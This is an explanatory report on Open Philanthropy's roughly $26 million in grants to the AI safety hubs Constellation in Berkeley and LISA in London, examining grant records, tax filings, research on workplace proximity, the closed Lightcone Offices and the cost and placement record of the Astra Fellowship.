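# Open Philanthropy's Funding of AI Safety Hubs: Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI

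## The funder, the two hubs and the grants

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, with human extinction as the worst case. Much of this work happens in small nonprofits, university groups and one-person projects, and many of the people doing it now share offices known as hubs. These hubs are reserved for people working on AI safety, admit them selectively, and provide desks, meals and events. The two main hubs are Constellation, in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, awarded them about $26.4 million between mid-2023 and March 2025, with 87 percent going to Constellation.

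### The funder

Open Philanthropy's staff look for grants worth making and recommend them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. This is why its announcements use the standard wording "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of..." and why many of the same grants are also listed on Good Ventures' site.

Open Philanthropy announced on November 18, 2025 that it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion and had first funded AI safety in 2015. It also turned its program areas into funds that other donors can contribute to. Donors other than Good Ventures had given over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the announcement. The organization made all the hub grants discussed below under its old name. A hub grant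 made today could include money from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

Most of the hub money came through a program called Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Capacity Building. A global catastrophic risk is one that could endanger billions of people, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. The program pays for people, training and infrastructure in fields concerned with these risks, rather than for particular research projects. It was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and longtermism is the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the program mainly finds and supports people who are, or could become, useful partners, critics and grantees. By mid-2025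 it had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, an average of roughly $380,000 each. Its hub grants total about $20 million, or at most 4 percent of that sum, but one pair of awards to Constellation totaled more than forty times the average grant.

These totals do not apply to the present. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, and lists Eli Rose, the program director for Capacity Building, as its team. The page gives figures of about 250 grants and $400 million, so the fund evidently covers a different set of grants from the old program.

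### Constellation

Constellation began inside Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, which announces a June 2023 grant, still describes it as "a project of Redwood Research" and says its Berkeley office was used by professionals from roughly 20 organizations, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Their stated aim, which was broader than AI, was to improve humanity's long-run future, for instance by reducing risks from "transformative technologies".

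Constellation was formed as a separate charity in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of its 2023 tax return that lists 13 employees and still classes it as a subordinate organization of Redwood. Redwood transferred $4,341,360 to it, made up of grant money that Redwood held for Constellation's use and other assets that belonged with the new entity. The two organizations also shared a leader for a while. Co-founder Nate Thomas ran Redwood for two years and then became Constellation's chief executive while chairing Redwood's board, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. By the time of its next grant, Open Philanthropy was calling Constellation "an independent research center".

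The charity is now called Constellation Institute. *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a fundraising page on the donation site Every.org, lists the same federal tax number as Constellation Research Center, so the charity changed its name but remains the same legal entity. The new name reflects a wider remit. Constellation presents the Berkeley research center, the office that Open Philanthropy first paid for, as a project of the institute. It lists four lines of work: placing people in jobs across the field, helping founders start organizations, helping existing organizations grow, and bringing people together.

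### The London Initiative for Safe AI

LISA started as a company, with no parent organization like Redwood to separate from, and later became a charity. The Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, dates its incorporation to June 19, 2023 and a change of name to October 24 of that year. The company adopted new articles in July 2024, amended them the following January, and joined the register on January 14, 2025. Its legal name is Safe AI London Ltd, and LISA is its working name. Its charitable objects are to advance education in AI safety, including through research and public debate, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI. Charles Ciumei KC, a barrister, chairs its five trustees, who include Ryan Kidd, a member of LISA's founding team, and Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR AI.

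LISA's office opened in September 2023, between the incorporation and the change of name. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, describes LISA's mission as supporting individual researchers and small organizations, and says that it charged long-term residents varying rates to cover its costs. The announcement names no funder for the opening months. The earliest support that Open Philanthropy mentions came in November 2023.

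Three of LISA's four grants probably predate its registration with the Charity Commission. LISA had no annual returns to file there until January 2025, so its early finances are harder to follow than Constellation's.

### The grants

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Office space in Berkeley | Global Catastrophic Risks, nothing narrower |
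| Constellation | 2024 | $3,200,000 | General support | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| Constellation | June 2024 | $16,750,000 (two grants) | Programs and related operating expenses | GCR Capacity Building |
| **Constellation, total** | | **$22,950,000** | | |
| LISA | Probably November 2023 | $237,000 | General support | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| LISA | Probably March 2024 | $821,248 (£640,000 over two years) | Coworking space in London | GCR Capacity Building |
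| LISA | July 2024 | $739,105 (£563,600) | General support | GCR Capacity Building |
| LISA | March 2025 | $1,647,005 (£1,268,000) | General support | GCR Capacity Building |
| **LISA, total** | | **$3,444,358** | | |

General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work. These totals exclude any awards made after March 2025.

Most of the dates are known to within a month. Open Philanthropy dates the first Constellation grant to June 2023, while Good Ventures' *Constellation — Coworking Space* lists May. The June 2024 date for the $16.75 million grant and the July 2024 date for LISA's award come from two other Good Ventures pages, *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* and *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support*. The dates of LISA's two earliest grants are less certain. Open Philanthropy's announcement of the July 2024 award mentioned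 support in November 2023 without giving an amount, so it could mean either the $237,000 or the £640,000.

Only two of these awards are explicitly for office space: the $3.0 million to Constellation in 2023 and the £640,000 for what Open Philanthropy called "a London coworking space". Together they make up about 14 percent of the $26 million total. The rest is general support, except for the $16.75 million award, which Open Philanthropy said was for research, "accelerating research", workshops on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), residencies and fellowships. Some of the general support surely went on rent and lunches, but the announcements don't show how much.

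Open Philanthropy's support for LISA started small and has grown quickly. The March 2025 grant was more than twice the size, in pounds, of the July 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* broadens the description of LISA from a center that supports the London AI safety community to one that also provides "infrastructural support for AI safety initiatives" and contributes to the governance of AI.

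Open Philanthropy has also paid for office space without founding or sustaining a hub. The clearest example is a pair of grants to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative for access fees at an existing shared office. Longterm Wiki, which republishes the funder's grant texts, gives the total as £23,575 (about $30,520) and the date as January 2025 in its entry *Oxford AI Safety Initiative — Office Access*. The entry's headline figure is $18,000. Open Philanthropy revised the amount in September 2025, so the headline figure may predate that change.

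Open Philanthropy has also funded workspaces that fall between a few desks in Oxford and a floor in Berkeley. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Canada — Toronto Coworking Space*, it gave about $135,000 in August 2023 for a one-year lease on a Toronto office for roughly fifteen people working on AI safety, or about $9,000 a person. Longterm Wiki's *Meridian — Operating Costs* records about $957,000 over three years, from September 2024, for a collaborative space in Cambridge, England. That grant also covers staff salaries, fellowships and retreats, so Meridian looks more like LISA in its early days than like the Toronto office.

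### What the grant record leaves out

The $22.95 million is probably an undercount of what Open Philanthropy has spent on Constellation. Some 20 organizations were already using the office in June 2023, so someone was paying for it before the first grant in Constellation's name, most likely Redwood from its own budget. The tax data also suggest an undercount. Redwood transferred $4.34 million to Constellation when the two organizations separated, at least $1.34 million more than the entire June 2023 grant. The difference could be earlier Open Philanthropy money, gifts from other donors, or furniture and deposits. Calculating the hub's full cost would require knowing how much of Redwood's funding went to the office, which can't be determined from the grants to Constellation.

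Open Philanthropy also filed the same hubs under different headings in different years. It placed Constellation's first grant under global catastrophic risks in general, the $3.2 million under its program on risks from advanced AI, and the $16.75 million under "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophes, which is how it used to describe GCR Capacity Building. It assigned LISA's $237,000 grant to the AI program and LISA's three other grants to Capacity Building. A reader who searched the database for Capacity Building grants alone would miss $6.4 million, about a quarter of the total. It is unclear whether the changes reflect different judgments about what a hub is for, or just which team had the budget that year.

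The most serious gap is the lack of reasoning. Open Philanthropy covered the $16.75 million in three sentences, which don't include the split between the two grants, the period over which Constellation was to spend the money, the results the funder hoped for or any reservations. The other announcements are about as short. Open Philanthropy presumably compared the grants with alternatives. Coefficient Giving explains that when a final goal, such as a lower chance of catastrophe, is too hard to measure, it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and a ranking of possible grants. The announcements of the hub grants include none of this, so outsiders can check the amounts but not the judgment behind them.

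### The awards beside Constellation's revenue

US charities report their income and spending each year on Form 990. For 2023, Cause IQ gives Constellation's revenue as $5,958,891 and its expenses as $2,812,000. The transfer from Redwood made up 73 percent of the revenue. Another $1,062,306, or 18 percent, came from "program services", the line for money a charity earns from its activities. For a coworking space, that would naturally include fees from the people and organizations using it. That leaves only about $554,000 in contributions. The 2023 figures therefore reflect the charity's setup more than an ordinary year's fundraising.

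Revenue then doubled to $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, another summary of the tax filings. The summary lists zero expenses, which must be a gap in the data, since the organization has a payroll. It also shows total assets rising from $4.5 million to $18.3 million. That $13.8 million increase is larger than the year's revenue, so it cannot consist of unspent donations alone. One possible explanation is a long office lease, because American accounting rules record the right to use the space as an asset, with a matching debt.

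Dividing Open Philanthropy's awards by Constellation's revenue does not show how far Constellation depends on that one funder, because an award is dated when the funder decides to make it, while revenue is recorded under accounting rules. For 2024, the calculation gives $19.95 million in awards over $12.6 million in revenue, or 158 percent, which is impossible as a share of income. If a donor promises three years of funding without conditions, the charity generally records nearly all of it in the year of the promise, and its revenue looks low for the next two years. If the donor attaches conditions, such as reaching a hiring target, the charity records the money only as it meets them. The announcement does not include the length or terms of the $16.75 million, so the money cannot be assigned to particular years.

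If both 2024 awards went to Constellation in full, at least $7.3 million of them must have counted as revenue in some year other than 2024. Constellation's own return would not resolve the remaining questions, because public copies of charity returns omit donors' names. But private foundations must list the grants they pay each year, so Good Ventures' filings are the better place to look, at least for any money it paid directly.

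## Why pay for a building: the argument, the evidence and the cost

The argument for hubs depends on several claims. People who share an office meet often and discuss unpublished ideas, and some of them then start projects together or hire each other. New organizations find desks, administrative help and an audience already in place. As a result, the field produces more or better safety research than if the money had gone elsewhere. A funder needs this last claim to be true, but it has the least evidence.

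### The argument for a hub in London

The fullest public case for a shared office is in LISA's founding announcement, where Fox and colleagues argue that the field loses people between training and employment. Programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, produce capable researchers, but many strong graduates then fail to find a safety job because existing organizations and universities have so few openings. According to the announcement, researchers who carry on alone are less productive, partly because they have nobody around to motivate them or challenge their ideas. A shared office gives them colleagues while they are without an employer.

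Founders of new organizations who lack a wide network also struggle to find co-founders and early hires, and they lose research time to setting up a legal entity that can receive grants. LISA planned to offer them fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organization receives and administers a new group's money. Fox and colleagues also say that ordinary offices suit the work badly, because some research conversations are too sensitive for strangers to overhear and nobody at the next desk can help install a machine learning package or spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea.

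The case for London in particular rests on the people and institutions already there. When LISA launched, London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit, founded an AI Safety Institute and made immigration easier for researchers. Many researchers and engineers in London could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. This seems the best reason for a second hub, since Constellation could not reach these people however much it spent.

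Being close to AI companies is less clearly an advantage, because it also makes it easier for those companies to hire LISA's residents. Fox and colleagues count a safety job in industry as a success for LISA, but whether it is one depends on what the companies do with the people they hire. The founders of an earlier hub in Berkeley came to have serious doubts about that.

In January 2025 the prediction-market company Manifold sent Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team a similar argument about location. Manifold's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) praised Constellation and two other Berkeley venues, but argued that San Francisco needed its own space because the leading AI companies and startups were there. San Francisco is across the bay from Berkeley, so the argument depends on even a short commute keeping useful people apart.

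### What the funder has published

LISA and Manifold were both asking for money. Open Philanthropy's announcements give almost no reasoning for the hub grants. The closest thing to a public argument from its staff about physical space seems to be about Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run the venue, and promised to examine whether it was less cost-effective than the alternatives. The net cost was meant to be far lower than the price because the owner could resell the building.

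Max Daniel, the Open Philanthropy staff member who later recommended ending the funding, said his main reason was a cost-effectiveness analysis. The analysis separated two benefits. For events that would have taken place anyway, the abbey only saved the cost of another venue. Other events happened because the abbey was available. The charity that owned the abbey completed the sale in November 2025, according to EV UK's *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*.

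The same distinction applies to hubs. If an organization would otherwise have rented an office, a free desk saves it the rent. Any further benefit must come from research, partnerships or organizations that would not have existed without the hub.

### Research on proximity

The effect of sharing a building is hard to measure because people who want to work together tend to choose offices near each other. The economist Christian Catalini studied an exception in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018). From 1997, the Jussieu science campus in Paris relocated its laboratories in five waves while workers removed asbestos from the buildings. A separate public body ran the operation, and labs often moved at short notice with little say over where they went. Catalini tracked which pairs of labs published together between 1980 and 2010. The moves brought 383 pairs into the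 same building and separated 248.

Moving into the same building increased the likelihood that two labs would collaborate by 3.5 times. The absolute change was small, about 1.5 percentage points a year, because only 0.4 percent of all pairs collaborated in a given year. Labs that moved apart did not collaborate significantly less afterwards. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that, in general, working near each other matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going.

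Three of Catalini's other results make the study less encouraging for hubs:

- **The effect was slow.** Joint papers did not increase until two years or more after the move. AI researchers publish faster than most laboratory scientists, so the delay might be shorter in a hub, but many trainees stay only a few months.
- **Labs that already worked on similar topics gained little.** For them the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Most people in a safety hub work in one small field and probably know of each other's work already. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the difference between similar and dissimilar labs could be chance.
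- **Neighbors became more alike.** After five years or more in the same building, labs were 20 percent more similar in the literature they cited. LISA wants to support many different research agendas so that they don't all fail together, and a shared office may work against that.

When labs in the same building collaborated, they were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations. But Catalini also cites an experiment in which spending 90 minutes together in a room sharing information raised researchers' chance of applying for a grant together by 75 percent. If introductions are the main benefit of sharing a building, workshops may provide much of that benefit without the cost of a building.

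The second study's setting is closer to that of a hub. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) examined 251 startups in a five-floor American coworking building between 2014 and 2017. Managers assigned vacant offices from a waiting list, so the startups mostly did not choose their neighbors. The researchers took it as a sign that knowledge had passed between two firms when one adopted a web technology, such as an analytics tool, that the other already used.

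Firms within 20 meters of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to do this. Beyond 20 meters, being on the same floor was no better than being on different floors, although kitchens and other common areas extended the range to about 30 meters. Firms gained the most from being close to firms unlike their own. Firms with a moderately diverse set of neighbors were also more likely to raise money, but only if they went to the building's weekly lunches. That finding is weaker, because firms chose whether to attend, and sociable founders may be better at raising money anyway.

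Choosing an analytics tool is very different from having a research idea but quite similar to the help with software that Fox and colleagues describe, so the study supports that part of their case fairly well. It also suggests that layout and shared meals matter more than the size of the building. Neither study measured whether proximity makes a whole field more productive. At Jussieu, labs overall did a smaller share of their work with other labs on campus during the moves, even though new neighbors began to collaborate.

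The hubs' own evidence does not fill the gap. In a 2024 fundraising appeal, LISA listed five papers with authors who worked mainly from its office, including *The Reversal Curse*, a well-known paper on a failure of language models to generalize. All five came out in September or October 2023, within weeks of the office opening, so the researchers must have done most of the work before it opened. The list shows that LISA attracted good researchers, which has some value, but it does not show that working there made them better researchers.

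### The price of a desk at LISA

The same appeal gave three possible budgets. A basic version, with staff wages and a minimal office for 120 researchers, would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 a researcher. Subsidized space for individuals and new organizations would raise the total to $2.28 million, or $19,000 a researcher. Research fellowships would bring it to $3.74 million. LISA expected to support ten fellows at about $100,000 each, which accounts for $1 million of the $1.46 million increase. The appeal does not itemize the rest.

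If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, ten basic places at these prices cost as much as one additional researcher. The office is then worth paying for if it makes its users at least roughly 10 percent more productive, or 19 percent counting the subsidies. This assumes that the additional researcher would be as good as the existing ones, and that the users would otherwise work somewhere free. If they would have rented desks, a smaller gain would be enough.

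A 10 percent gain seems plausible for someone who would otherwise work alone at home, but is less obvious for an established organization that could run its own office. The $10,000 figure may also be too low. Only the larger budgets include subsidies, which suggests that users would pay for some of their own space under the basic budget.

Office costs vary widely across Open Philanthropy's other grants. The Toronto office cost about $9,000 a person for a year, close to LISA's basic figure. At the high end, Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* (2023) records $7.64 million for leasing and refurbishing a coworking office in Harvard Square.

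### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021. It was for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality, a movement that promotes clear thinking and has long had close ties to AI safety. Between 500 and 600 people used the office, including guests, and three organizations had their main office there. Lightcone closed it in March 2023 and published internal messages from Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explaining why. These messages are the most detailed account available of a hub's costs and disappointments.

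The office cost about $110,000 a month: $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Staff time added roughly $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. A second floor doubled the rent for five or six months. The full cost over the office's life was closer to $3 million. Lightcone estimated that its rent was 1.5 times what it needed to be, because it had used WeWork, a flexible-office company, to open within three weeks and keep the freedom to leave.

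Cost was not the main reason for closing. Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. Habryka's objection was that the office helped the surrounding community grow, and he no longer trusted that community to do good. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major effective altruist donor, had greatly increased his doubts. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably sped up the technology they feared. He could no longer justify "pouring gas into this existing engine". (His worries about status and exclusion belong with the later discussion of insularity.)

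Pace had more practical complaints. Running the office well would have required him to spend at least a fifth of his working week there, and an office is hard to experiment with once people depend on it. He also saw few new projects come out of it, except between people who already knew each other well. This is direct evidence against the claim that hubs produce collaborations, though it comes from one observer. Pace was also writing about 17 months after the office opened, which is earlier than Catalini found any effect at Jussieu.

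The two founders' criticisms are in tension. Habryka worried that hubs could do harm by accelerating the people inside them, but they can do much harm this way only if they are effective. Pace doubted that this hub was working very well. A funder who trusts the field more than Habryka did could set his criticism aside but would still have to answer Pace's.

Readers raised several objections. One was that a particular office could do good even if the wider community did harm, since its managers choose whom to admit. Pace replied that the office had been meant to serve the effective altruism community, and that Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it. Other readers described benefits that the founders' messages had mostly left out. A trainee estimated that being around other alignment researchers had more than tripled their rate of learning. Pace had interviewed 16 users before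 the closure and became more hopeful about building something similar. Lightcone went on to run Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue focused more on events, and Pace later said that the team had never concluded that physical spaces were unimportant.

### Paying for people instead

One commenter argued that the money could have supported far more research in Europe. Assuming that 30 people worked in the Lightcone Offices full time and would have been a third less productive without them, the commenter estimated that the offices added the equivalent of 10 people's work. The commenter claimed that, for the same $185,000 a month, a funder could pay for the salary, lodging and office space of five times as many people in Europe, 50 in all, who would not otherwise be doing this work.

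The $185,000 is a mistake, because another commenter had read Lightcone's $75,000 of staff time as a monthly cost when it was yearly. The cost of supporting a person is also very low, at $3,700 a month, or about $44,000 a year. LISA's figure for a research fellow was more than twice that. The table shows how many additional full-time researchers, or the equivalent in extra work, the monthly budget buys under these and other assumptions.

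| Assumptions | Office | Direct funding |
|---|---|---|
| The commenter's original figures | 10 | 50 |
| Monthly cost corrected to $116,000 | 10 | 31 |
| Corrected cost, and $100,000 a year per researcher | 10 | 14 |
| As above, with new researchers half as productive as the office's users | 10 | 7 |
| Corrected cost and $100,000 per researcher, but the office raises output by only a tenth of a full-time workload per user | 3 | 14 |

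Direct funding is still better in most rows of the table, but its advantage shrinks from five to one to 1.4 to one once the cost is corrected and researchers are paid at LISA's rate. Which option is better then depends on how much the office helps its users and how good the new recruits would be, and nobody has measured either. The figure of 30 users is also a guess, but a reasonable one, since Lightcone bought about 40 standing desks. The commenter also expected to start with five people and reach 50 only by the end of the year, so the early months would have produced much less than the table shows.

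Pace replied that, in his experience, people will take free money and nominally try to please the donor, but getting them to do specific, difficult work is much harder. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams already existed. His argument favors supporting established hubs over opening one in a city with few safety researchers and hoping that more will appear.

He also argued that the office had not taken money from anything else, because the major funders had more to give than they could find good uses for. If so, a funder could have paid for both the Lightcone Offices and the European alternative. But this was already becoming less true when the office closed, and Habryka acknowledged that funding had become scarcer after FTX. By 2024 LISA was offering donors a cheaper version of its plans in case they would not fund the full ones.

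## Who works in the hubs and what they do there

The benefits that supporters of hubs describe come from the other people in the office, so a hub's value depends heavily on whom its managers admit. LISA mostly provides office space to the people and organizations it admits. Constellation does that too, but it also runs a growing set of programs that bring people to Berkeley for a few months. The best known, the Astra Fellowship, tries to move its fellows into permanent safety jobs.

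### How people get in

LISA grants membership to individuals, organizations and training programs. According to LISA's 2024 appeal, its research director, operations director and an advisory board of leaders from member organizations decided on applications. The board included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Callum McDougall, the founder of ARENA. The directors and board looked for research competence, agreement with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". Most residents needed a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, which LISA sought from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers. In early 2025 LISA advertised for its first chief executive, who would lead a staff of five and coordinate admissions.

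These rules favor people who already have someone in the field to vouch for them. Newcomers can get in more easily through LISA's training programs, which choose their own participants.

Residents get a desk they can use at any hour, lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, and help with visas and housing, according to Fox and colleagues. Affiliate members can attend talks and workshops. Short-term visitors pay nothing, while long-term residents pay according to their circumstances, and donors make up the difference. According to LISA's appeal, Open Philanthropy and a program called Lightspeed Grants funded the first six months, which the grant record does not show.

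Constellation is less open about its admissions. Its *Programs* describes ongoing access for "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and benefits from being nearby, and shorter visits for safety researchers and experienced professionals from other industries. The description doesn't include prices or identify who decides on admission. If all the program-service revenue that Cause IQ lists for 2023 came from people using the office, their fees covered about 38 percent of that year's expenses.

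The other ways in are programs with fixed terms:

| Program | Intended for | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellowship | People already working full-time on AI safety | 3–6 months | Housing, travel, meals and a desk, but normally no stipend |
| Astra Fellowship | People who want a full-time safety job or want to start an organization | 5 months | Stipend, mentor, and computing budget for technical fellows |
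| Founders Residency | Founders who have settled on what to build | 6 months | Desks, advice and introductions, but no funding |
| Generator Residency | Organizers, managers, recruiters and other generalists | 3 months | Stipend, housing, mentors and a project budget |

### The organizations inside

LISA's first tenants were Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception; Leap Labs, which studies how models work internally; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research; and an extension of the MATS program. By early 2025 the office also housed Pivotal Research, LASR Labs, the PIBBSS Fellowship and Catalyze Impact, all of which run programs for researchers or founders. People affiliated with more than 50 other organizations and universities also worked there.

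In its call for summer 2026 applicants, LASR Labs said it shared the office with organizations including Apollo, BlueDot, ARENA and Pivotal. Leap Labs still appeared in LISA's April 2025 strategy document but not in LASR's list. It may have left, although LASR was only giving examples. LISA has kept at least three of its original five tenants, and most of the newcomers are training programs, whose participants leave after a few months.

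Constellation's tenants are harder to identify. In November 2026 Constellation said that its seven-floor building housed more than 25 organizations, compared with roughly 20 in June 2023. It publishes no usable list of them. The directory in Constellation's *Network & Research* still consisted of placeholder text, with OpenAI and Redwood Research as sample entries. Redwood is the most likely tenant, since the office began as its project. Constellation also quotes praise for the office from the directors of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in the technology. Their comments suggest that they have worked there, but don't show that either organization has desks there now.

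The number of people at Constellation has grown faster than the number of organizations. An early Constellation call for visiting fellows gave a figure of over 100 people a week, and The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute* gave over 200. By 2026 the figure was over 300, though Constellation sometimes described these as visitors and sometimes as visits, so a person who comes in four days a week could count once or four times. Much of the growth probably came from fellows, visitors and larger teams. The charity's own staff has also grown, from 13 employees in 2023 to 33 people, including an executive chef, on its staff page in November 2026.

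### Visitors, founders and generalists

The Visiting Fellowship began in January 2024 as a program for around 20 researchers. Constellation created it for people from outside the Bay Area who have spent little time in the office. Fellows do their own work and have no compulsory activities, but Constellation asks them to come in at least three days a week on average and limits them to six months in any two years (*Visiting Fellowship*). Short stays make sense if, as Clancy concluded, proximity matters most at the start of a working relationship.

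The Founders Residency appears to be the relaunch of an older incubator, which gave new organizations four months of funding. The residency provides no funding and takes no equity. Constellation will admit three to six teams of up to four people each for January 2027, and expects most of them to have funding already. It offers the others introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. It won't provide fiscal sponsorship, one of the services that Fox and colleagues thought new groups needed most. The new design makes the program cheaper to run but its effect harder to detect, because teams that arrive with money and a tested plan have a good chance of surviving anyway.

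Constellation runs the Generator Residency with Kairos, an organization that trains people for AI safety work. In their announcement, the two organizations argued that the field had too few people who could run programs, recruit staff and start organizations. They counted more than 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, compared with about seven programs and 300 fellows for people outside research. Postings for non-research jobs often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five candidates who met the core requirements.

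The first cohort had 27 residents in summer 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, by Kairos and Constellation, describes their projects, which included a shared directory of applicants to safety programs, a workshop for mid-career professionals and a weekend introducing 40 champion debaters to AI safety. Other residents worked as chiefs of staff or built research tools. Many of these projects recruit, train or place other people, so any effect on safety research is indirect.

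In the announcement, Kairos and Constellation also said they thought additional researchers were adding less value than before, especially those outside the top 10 percent. If they are right, Astra's technical stream needs to find exceptional people or make its fellows much better.

### The Astra Fellowship

Constellation announced Astra in 2023 as a chance for around 20 people to do safety research with experienced advisors from January 8 to April 1, 2024. It covered housing and travel. At least part of the money for living costs came from AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, gave accepted applicants $15,000 each for ten weeks of independent research.

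Astra had become much longer by January 2026. Applications opened in late August 2025 for four weeks, and applicants heard back in early November. The main term ran from January to the end of March, with an extension to the end of June. The next cohort started in September 2026 and runs to February 2027. Constellation divided it into two streams, and fellows based in Britain can work from LISA.

Fellows in the empirical stream do machine learning research on topics including alignment, model evaluations, AI control (keeping a system safe even if it works against its operators) and scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to check). Applicants need strong Python skills and a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists four stages of selection: an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check,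 work tests and an interview. Accepted fellows hear project ideas from their host organization and choose one with their mentor.

The strategy and governance stream is for people who can handle loosely defined problems, such as how to verify an international agreement on AI or prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. Constellation created it after organizations in its building complained that candidates from established safety programs often lacked strategic judgment and initiative. Constellation sought experienced safety professionals, promising junior candidates and mid-career people from fields such as law and national security. A few of the most experienced participants can work without a mentor. Selection has three stages, and each mentor can set work tests or ask for writing samples, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

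Both streams require at least two references and encourage applicants to include one from someone in Constellation's network. That probably helps the staff judge applicants, but it also favors people who already know the field.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 11 mentors for empirical work and 34 for strategy and governance, including staff of Coefficient Giving. Fellows meet their mentor every week and also see a research manager employed by Constellation. The research manager's team also supports the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. Other staff help Astra fellows find jobs or start organizations.

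### The cost of a fellow

A fellow receives $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. That is about $100,000 a year, almost exactly what LISA expected to pay for a research fellow. Empirical fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, or $75,000 in total, which brings the direct cost to about $117,000 per fellow. The latest call describes the computing budget as "up to" $15,000, so the actual cost could be well below that. Strategy fellows have a $2,000 travel budget and no listed computing budget, so they cost about $44,000.

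Desks, meals and staff are additional costs. A desk would add only about $8,000 per fellow, even at $20,000 a year, which is twice LISA's basic price. Staff time could add much more. Without these costs, a cohort of 20 empirical fellows would cost up to $2.34 million, or 14 percent of the $16.75 million that Open Philanthropy awarded Constellation in June 2024. The size of the current cohort is not public, so this estimate only illustrates the scale.

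Computing makes up 64 percent of an empirical fellow's direct cost. A funder could pay for it without paying for a hub, and the fellow could use it to do research anywhere. The case for running Astra in Berkeley therefore depends on what mentors, people working nearby and introductions add to that research and to the fellow's later career.

### Placement and the counterfactual

Constellation's main evidence for Astra is that over 80 percent of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include Redwood, AI companies, the American and British government AI institutes, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The forum post *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd* makes the weaker claim that 80 percent "landed" such jobs after the program, whether or not they still hold them.

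Constellation has announced that it planned for around 20 people in the first cohort, but not how many attended. If exactly 20 did, "over 80 percent" means at least 17 people, and each person changes the rate by five percentage points. Constellation uses that cohort's results to advertise its current five-month fellowship, although the earlier program lasted twelve weeks and apparently cost much less.

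Selection is the larger problem, because Astra's staff choose applicants through coding tests, work tests, references and interviews, as employers do, and many who pass would have found safety jobs anyway. Four of the first cohort's mentors, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, were also teaching in MATS that winter, as a commenter on Constellation's announcement pointed out, so some fellows could have worked with the same mentor there. The strategy stream will make the rate even less informative, because some of its fellows already have years of full-time safety work behind them and could count as successes on their first day.

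A funder cares about the difference between the placement rate with Astra and the rate the same people would have reached without it. The table shows how the direct cost of each additional person in a safety job depends on the rate without Astra. It assumes 20 empirical fellows at $117,000 each, 80 percent of whom end up in safety jobs.

| Would have found a safety job anyway | Additional people in the field | Direct cost per additional person |
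|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12 | $195,000 |
| 40 percent | 8 | $292,500 |
| 60 percent | 4 | $585,000 |
| 75 percent | 1 | $2,340,000 |

These figures leave out the research fellows do during the program and the benefit when someone gets a better job or starts one sooner. Even so, the same 80 percent could result from either a good investment or a poor one.

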